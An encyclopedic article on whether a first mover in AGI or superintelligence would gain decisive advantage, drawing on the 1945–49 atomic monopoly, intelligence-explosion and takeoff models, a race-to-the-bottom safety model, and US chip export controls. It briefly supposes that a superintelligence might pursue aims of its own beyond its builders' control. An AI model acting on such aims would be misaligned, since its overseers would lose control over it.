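# Technological advantage and great-power competition over AGI and superintelligence

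## The first-mover claim and the atomic monopoly of 1945–1949

The first-mover claim is that the first state to build AI as capable as the best human experts, or far more capable, would gain an advantage that no other state could undo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". Many who accept the claim conclude that the United States must get there before China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) instead argues that the mere possibility of such an advantage could set off an arms race that everyone loses. Both supporters and sceptics of the first-mover claim cite the four years after 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

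### What the claim is about

Most military AI is narrow, meaning that it works in one domain. A state with a better program for picking out vehicles in drone footage gains an edge in that domain, much as it would with better radar. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Those tasks include designing weapons, breaking into computer networks, planning an economy and doing AI research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI and have little to offer on AGI or superintelligence.

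Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and people disagree about how to tell whether it has. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, and a few writers say AGI is already here.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI. A state's lead is how many months its best AI is ahead of another state's.

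The strongest form of advantage is decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state that could win any war at heavy cost, or that got its way in most negotiations, would not meet this definition. Bostrom's "it" can be any kind of project, such as a company or a small group, but in the geopolitical version of the claim it is a state.

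### Four links

The claim sounds like one proposition, but it is a chain:

1. One state gets ahead of the others in AI.
2. Fast progress widens the gap, so that rivals fall further behind.
3. The gap turns into military or economic dominance.
4. The leader uses that dominance before its rivals catch up or strike.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Two states might reach AGI within weeks of each other. A leader might get well ahead and then lose its lead to imitation or theft. A government that could dominate the world might decide not to. The probabilities also multiply, so a reader who gives each of the four links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

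A technological lead does not automatically give a state dominance. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to impose the political order it wanted in any of them. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, since American forces did overthrow the government there. His extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently turned away visitors from industrial societies, though nobody has tried very hard to conquer it. Still, the examples show that winning battles is different from controlling a society, and that how much a leading state will sacrifice for control matters as much as its technology.

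The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires offer some support for the first-mover claim. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant cited them as cases in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had large numbers of local allies and that European diseases caused many of the deaths. Another reply was that a superintelligence would recruit local allies too. The conquests remain evidence that a small technological elite can sometimes take over a large society if it has help and the victims have no time to adapt.

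Mateusz also separates the chain from two questions that usually accompany it: whether American dominance would be good, and whether racing for it remains the best policy once rivals respond. A person could accept all four links and still answer no to either question.

### How rivals respond

The main lesson of the older literature on war is that rivals will respond. Three ideas from that literature recur throughout the debate over AI.

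In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and provoke a response. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. If the United States builds AGI only because it fears that China will, China still sees an American AGI project and has to plan for the worst use of it.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that its losses would outweigh its gains. Nuclear weapons made this idea central to strategy. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, wrote that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

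Nuclear deterrence requires that a state still have forces able to retaliate after a surprise attack, which is called second-strike capability. Missile submarines and mobile launchers provide it because they are hard to find, though whether a superintelligence could find the submarines is disputed. When both sides have second-strike capability, neither can disarm the other, so striking first no longer makes sense. A state without it may feel pressure to launch a preventive attack, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

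### The monopoly in numbers

The United States tested its first atomic device on 16 July 1945 in New Mexico. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the lead as four years, one month and thirteen days, or about 49 months.

For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count and total explosive yield. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists more warheads for every year.

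| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Total megatons, same source | Weapons, NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official series is probably the better one, since its yearly figures for weapons built and retired add up to its totals. In that series, the United States owned thirteen bombs or fewer, each with a yield of about 20 kilotons, for more than half of the monopoly. The sums also show that the totals are year-end counts. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* says the United States had barely a dozen weapons in 1948, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. That count fits the start of the year but not the end.

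The United States built the kind of arsenal people now associate with nuclear war only after it had lost its atomic monopoly. American factories produced 123 atomic bombs in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The total yield of the stockpile was 4.19 megatons that year and 2,880 megatons by 1955.

### Two ways to use it

American officials and intellectuals knew that the monopoly would not last, and they argued over what to do with it in the meantime.

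One proposal was to trade the monopoly for international control. The American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 set out a path towards eliminating nuclear weapons through cooperation between states. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and cooperative security measures for enforcement, included no immediate punishment for cheats, and depended on Soviet cooperation. Bernard Baruch, the American representative at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, revised the plan and presented it on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his version, an international agency would take over uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology generally, and the United States would in time give up its bombs. But the permanent members of the Security Council would also have to give up their veto on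 atomic matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment.

The offer looked poor to Moscow. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 forum post, explains that the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that America would eventually disarm. Without a veto, Stalin could also expect the United States and its friends to outvote him. Soviet diplomats demanded a rewrite, and negotiations continued until the Soviet atomic test of 1949 made them pointless. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than the plan proposed.

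Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, review the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies, and find that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Support was not enough in this case because the two countries could not agree on who should act first. The United States would not disarm before it had inspections, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors while America kept its bombs. Each position was reasonable on its own, which makes this a clear example of the security dilemma.

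The other answer was for America to threaten a first strike, and carry it out if necessary, while the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, at times supported preventive nuclear war, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts. So did John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. People often attribute to him the remark, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reasoned that the Soviet Union would certainly get the bomb, that war between two nuclear powers was then inevitable, and that America should fight now because a later war would be far more destructive.

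The argument holds if its second step is true, but that step looks weakest in hindsight because the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* objects that one lucky outcome proves little, and that if the chance of all-out nuclear war was really 90%, von Neumann was right and the world was lucky. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives this objection some support. During the crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). Still, von Neumann needed near-certainty of war to justify deliberately killing millions of people, and no evidence from then or since shows that war was nearly certain.

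### Why the bomb did not bring dominance

The United States gained a great deal from the bomb, including, according to AI Frontiers, unparalleled international influence. But it did not gain control over the Soviet Union, or even the ability to stop the Soviets from building their own bomb.

The small size of the American arsenal explains part of this. Thirteen bombs of 20 kilotons could have killed an enormous number of people, but they could not have destroyed a large industrial country. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group points out that the Soviet Union lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, yet recovered and won. The United States built seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, which casts doubt on another participant's scenario, in which it attacked in the first year and quickly replenished its supply while the Soviet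 Union was off balance. Perhaps it would have built them faster during a war.

The United States would also have had to deliver the bombs in B-29 and later B-36 bombers, which were slow next to the new jet fighters. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* doubts that it could have dropped a single bomb on Soviet soil in those years. That seems too strong because, as another commenter observes, a single successful bomber could cripple a city. But losses on the way would have shrunk an already small arsenal, and much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret, scattered sites that the bombers could not have targeted.

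Meanwhile, the Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Europe. An attack on Moscow would very likely have led the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe, and the American nuclear stockpile of 1949 was too small to stop an invasion. The Soviet Union could not strike the United States, but its ability to seize Western Europe, which the United States most wanted to protect, gave it a deterrent of a kind before it had any nuclear weapons.

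Secrecy also failed. The United States hid the atomic project from its Soviet ally during the war, but von Neumann was confident even then that Soviet spies had many details of the design. Hiroshima may have mattered more than the spying. The warring states had pursued many kinds of superweapons, and according to the same forum discussion, the valuable secret was which of them would work. The bombing revealed this to everyone, so any country with enough good engineers and the heavy industry to refine uranium or plutonium knew where to spend its money. The Americans did not know how long their monopoly would last. Some planners reportedly expected a Soviet bomb to take ten to twenty years. With that much time, leaders would have had little reason to gamble right away.

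The American government chose not to use its atomic monopoly to seek world domination. Killing millions of people in a war that nobody could present as self-defence would have been immoral and politically unacceptable at home. Caution was another reason, since a state that already benefits from the existing order will rarely risk everything for an even chance of ruling the world.

Because the United States never tried to turn the monopoly into domination, the case cannot prove that an attempt would have failed. Still, the United States had a complete monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history, a better position than any AI developer has today, and ended up with influence and then an arms race.

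### How superintelligence might differ

Some of the differences between the atomic bomb and AI make the precedent less favorable to the first-mover claim. In 1945 the United States faced a rival with no nuclear weapons, whereas an American or Chinese leader in AI would face one that already has them. A rival's bomb was also easy to detect. British and American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test, although the Modern War Institute recounts that some senior officials in Washington at first refused to believe the result. No comparable instrument will detect the first superintelligence, so a leader might not know that it had one, and a follower might panic over one that did not exist. Finally, the United States never had to worry that its bombs would pursue aims of their own, but a superintelligence might, and a state that builds one and fails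 to control it has gained no advantage.

Other differences between superintelligence and the atomic bomb favour the first-mover claim. Slow bomb production still limited the United States four years after its first test. Software has no such stage, because once the code exists, a developer can run as many copies as it has compute for. A superintelligence might also let a state disable its rivals' forces without killing anyone. Most of what restrained the United States in the 1940s would then no longer apply, since so much of that restraint came from horror at the killing that atomic war would involve.

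But easy copying also helps the follower. The Soviet Union still needed years of industrial work after stealing a bomb design, while a follower that steals a finished AI model needs only the chips to run it.

The largest difference is that a bomb contributes nothing to the design of the next bomb. AI might speed up the making of better AI, a feedback loop that writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months could then grow, whereas the 49-month atomic lead shrank to nothing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* asserts that the winner's period of monopoly would be "near infinity", but the atomic case offers no evidence that the feedback would behave this way. In a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, says that Chinese laboratories are behind the American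 ones, but not by years. He sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the bomb, unless the advantage is decisive at once.

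## 1965–2016: How a lead in AI could become dominance

The idea that a lead in AI might grow by itself goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked on Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once engineers had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

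Good published the best-known version of his argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than any human could. Those machines could then design even better ones, in what Good called an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

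Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine would be. If the first redesign adds 50% of the original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines never reach twice the original ability. The argument also leaves out how long each redesign takes and how many countries are doing the same thing. But in 1962 Good wrote that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

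### Takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defined "takeoff" as the period between AI that matches one ordinary person and AI that vastly exceeds all of humanity working together. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for states that fear an arms race to negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Governments could use existing institutions but could not build new ones, and a state might keep its project secret throughout. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so it could be over before anyone outside the project noticed. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he conceded that nothing in history has changed the world as quickly as the other two would.

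He summed up the speed of a takeoff in one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom admits that the expression is only qualitative until somebody decides how to measure its terms.

He gave several reasons why recalcitrance might drop at about the human level. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but much faster, might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers, and if the program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware. Both reasons are weaker now than they were in 2014. Developers already train their models on much of the internet, so they have no comparable store of unused text left, and a model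 that fills a data centre costs far more to scale up than a program on a PC. However, the chips that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it.

Optimisation power comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. Bostrom calls the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined the "crossover". After that, any gain in the system's intelligence also adds to the effort going into the next improvement. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

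KatjaGrace remarked in the reading group on Bostrom's book that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. A country that moved first would therefore have trouble pulling far ahead until its own AI was doing most of the work of improving itself.

Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. The atomic lead had lasted 49 months. The gaps in space were shorter. The first American satellite followed Sputnik by just under four months, and John Glenn orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin. If gaps in AI are similar and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else has started. If it lasts thirty years, even a follower four years behind will go through most of it alongside the leader. Takeoffs of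 intermediate length are harder to judge, and their outcome depends on the shape of the growth curve.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose the follower travels the same path as the leader, L months later, and that capability doubles every D months. The leader is then L ÷ D doublings ahead, so it is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a lead of 12 months:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings ahead | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
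|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 |

If both sides keep doubling their capability every four months, a leader that is eight times as capable as its rival today will still be eight times as capable in ten years. Steady exponential growth, however fast, keeps this ratio constant, and the ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks.

A lead can grow greatly even if the doubling time doesn't shrink to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026), the main recent analysis of the subject, points out that AI that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and the leader is 12 months ahead, so it is twice as capable as the follower. Once the leader's AI is good enough to provide the tenfold speed-up, its capability doubles every 1.2 months. The follower's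 AI reaches that level 12 months later, by which time the leader has doubled ten more times and is 1,024 times as capable as the follower. The ratio then holds steady again, because both sides are doubling every 1.2 months.

The follower in this example stays 12 months behind throughout, so it will be able to do in a year whatever the leader can do today. The leader therefore has about a year to turn its huge lead in capability into a permanent advantage, for example by leaving its rival unable to run an AI programme. A leader that spends the year selling software and curing diseases will benefit, but it will not gain dominance.

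The meaning of "1,024 times as capable" depends on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for chess players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The ratio is most meaningful as a measure of labour, with the leader getting 1,024 times as much AI work out of the same chips. This is close to what Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls a speed explosion, as opposed to an intelligence explosion. More labour doesn't always improve results in proportion, since a navy with 1,024 times as many analysts would not be 1,024 times as likely to find a submarine. Ord also doubts that even unlimited computing would make current kinds of AI good at tasks where there is no clean way to mark the answers.

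### Would growth accelerate?

Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the participants in the 2023 expert survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. This is opinion, but the models at least show what that opinion is based on.

Most models of AI self-improvement start from one equation, in which an AI's ability, A, grows at a rate of k × Aʳ, where k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In Bostrom's terms, r is above 1 when recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, falls as the AI gets better.

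The value of r depends on two kinds of diminishing returns that economists allow for in research. First, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. Second, ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. The exponent on research labour is λ, and the strength of the second effect is β. If AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and A measures how efficiently AI uses those chips, then r = 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.3 and an explosion, while a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8 and a gradual slowdown in percentage growth. Small differences in λ and β can therefore determine whether the leader pulls away, and nobody can measure either number well.

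The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the simplest explosive case in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinite speed at the end of year four. Put a follower on the same curve one year behind:

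| Years since the leader began | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 3.9 | 40 | 3.6 | 11 |

The race looks close for three years, and nearly all of the gap opens in the last few months. This is why people who expect this kind of growth care so much about leads that look trivial.

Ord's main finding is that such growth is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Generation times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on shrink fast enough, since they never add up to more than a year, but a half, a third,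 a quarter and so on do not, since their sum grows without limit. If rounds have any minimum length, a singularity is impossible, no matter how much each round achieves.

There is very probably a minimum length for each round of improvement. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but this brings little improvement once the easy changes are done. Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while and then stop accelerating. He describes four phases, each with fairly clear implications for a race between two countries. While humans do the research, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. As AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, the ratio widens. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential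 again and the ratio stays constant at a much higher level. Finally, the leader hits a ceiling and the follower catches up.

The last phase weakens the first-mover claim if both countries face the same ceiling, but they might not. Ord lists the type of chip, the type of algorithm and the supply of training data among the possible ceilings. A country with better chips might level off at a higher point and stay there.

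Neither government could easily tell which phase it was in. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

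In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that AI that improves AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. Rendall and colleagues consider the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) and an essay by Tom Reed perhaps the strongest cases against the idea. Mateusz is more agnostic, and complains that nobody knows what conditions self-improvement requires, where it would stop or whether it would come soon enough to justify a national project.

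KatjaGrace asked the reading group why intelligence should explode when money invested to make more money grows steadily. One participant answered that modern economic growth looks steady only from inside a modern economy, and would look explosive to someone from a premodern one. That is a fair reply, but it also suggests that people living through an intelligence explosion might see growth that is very fast by past standards and spread over many countries and companies.

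### How a follower catches up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has heard this last point many times. His 2019 AI Impacts essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases it. According to the argument, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, growth will be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and trade and theft will spread it. Other projects will always be only slightly behind the leader, and they will form coalitions against it.

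Kokotajlo disagrees, because the same lead is a larger technological advantage when progress is faster. If AI speeds up technology tenfold, a three-year lead equals thirty years of progress at the old pace. With a hundredfold speedup, a lead of about four months is enough. Thirty years separates the biplanes of 1915 from the jets of 1945, and an air force of biplanes would not have lasted long against jets. The leader could also keep its discoveries to itself instead of publishing or selling them.

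He allows that the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows exponentially with the lead, so if capability doubles every month, a theft that cuts the lead from twelve months to three cuts the ratio from 4,096 to 8. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. That depends largely on what the spies steal. A stolen model lets the follower catch up on the day of the theft, but if the leader's models improve every month, the follower has to steal again or learn to make its own improvements.

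The comparison with jets also overlooks the need to build them. Sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues argue that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. AI needs factories and power stations too. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model national AI programmes as S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then flatten as chips, electricity, water or skilled staff run short. Their model is qualitative, so it gives no dates, but it implies that a follower can secure more of these inputs or try to deprive the leader of them, as well as inventing faster.

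### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without a military breakthrough, by growing so rich that other countries have little power in comparison. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group, write that if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" (quoted in Rendall et al.). If one country had that progress to itself for most of the decade, its economy could become larger than all the others combined.

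A large state could turn a lead in AI into dominance much more easily than a company could, because it starts with a larger share of world output. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant discussed the estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of total output. He was right, since 10,000 times a billion dollars is $10 trillion, and the world economy was then about $80 trillion. A country that begins with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, has to grow only threefold relative to everyone else to reach half, and 27-fold to reach 90%.

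How long this takes depends on the difference in growth rates. If the country's economy grew 5% a year while the rest of the world's grew 3%, it would need 57 years to reach half of world output. If it grew 30% a year instead, it would reach half in less than five years and 90% in about fourteen. No large economy has ever sustained 30% growth, so the second case assumes that AI would make it possible.

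It also assumes that the others stay at 3%. If AI raised every country's growth to 30%, their shares would stay the same, just as steady doubling leaves the ratio between two AI programmes unchanged. RAND, an American think tank, calls a lead that widens by itself a "decisive economic advantage". Businesses pay to use the leader's AI, the leader spends the money on better AI, and this continues until followers can no longer catch up through policy or competition. A second country could break the loop by renting the leader's AI. The leader could refuse, but it would then lose revenue it needs to keep improving its AI.

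Seizing wealth is also easier than creating it. Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to take over the world. The wealth of a state with an army and nuclear weapons is harder to seize. But the United States had by far the world's largest economy during its atomic monopoly, and it still did not achieve dominance.

### What racing does to safety

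All of this assumes that the winner's AI works as intended. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple game-theoretic model to examine how cautious a competitor can be when the first to finish takes nearly everything.

Each team in their model has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

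A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect s × (1 − e). To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. Cutting corners pays if

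s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e.

So the leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%, the same effect as doubling its lead.

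Under the formula, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity has no need to cut corners. A hawk could read this as a reason to get as far ahead as possible, but the steps that lengthen a lead can also make the rival more hostile. If a government increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by measures that raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The model does not show which effect is larger in practice, but it does show that policymakers have to consider both.

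The number of teams and what they know also matter. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.5, so that luck and skill can make somewhat more difference than dropping every precaution:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
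| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in every row. But at higher values of µ, when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower it, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

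The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Ignorance is safest, because a team that does not know its own position cannot know that a rival is close behind. Learning the rival's position as well can help or hurt, depending on enmity, as the bottom two rows show. This complicates the hope that openness between governments will calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, but concede that the secrecy that might reduce risk in the model could make trust harder to build.

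The percentages are not forecasts. Besides cutting corners, a real follower can steal the leader's AI, attack its data centres or offer a deal. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Some people in a cold war might well feel that way. Most importantly, every team in the model knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Nobody building AGI knows this, and a government that underestimates the danger will take more risk than the equations predict.

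## 2017–2026: Chip export controls as a way to keep a lead

Governments began to make a lead in AI an official aim. In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

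In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected a fixed margin of that kind. He said in a speech that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This goal gave the United States a reason to hold its rival back even if it was improving fast enough to stay two generations ahead. It began doing so three weeks later.

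### From chips to a lead

Export controls are based on the assumption that having fewer chips would leave China with less compute and therefore weaker AI, which would prolong the American lead. Chips are the easiest place to intervene because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

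Export controls can fail in several ways. Smugglers can bring chips into China, Chinese factories can make them, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. A developer short of compute can also use its compute more efficiently with better software, train its model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or steal the stronger model.

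A simple calculation shows how long a shortage of chips might delay a country. Suppose better software cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could then match its rival's best current model in about 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. With a fifth of the compute, it would need about a year and a half. Each halving of the follower's compute adds a little under eight months. Even a very large difference in hardware therefore gives only a fairly modest lead in time. Controls may gain more time than this if software improvements depend on experiments that need a lot of compute. They would also matter more during an intelligence explosion, when each month of lead is more important.

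### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. BIS later said its rule of 7 October 2022 was meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

The limit on chip purchases was based on a score that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included transfer speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

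To limit which chips China could make, BIS required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that produced advanced memory chips or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer. Americans also needed a licence to work for such factories.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed just inside the limits:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed, GB/s | American policy on sales to China |
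|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The A800 was an A100 with slower links, so in October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly the score divided by the area of the chip. This made it harder to get round the limit by wiring together many smaller chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the other main changes, which covered more chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through middlemen.

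The H20 met the new limits too. It had less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's best chip at the time, but its memory was faster, and memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the same rule extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods.

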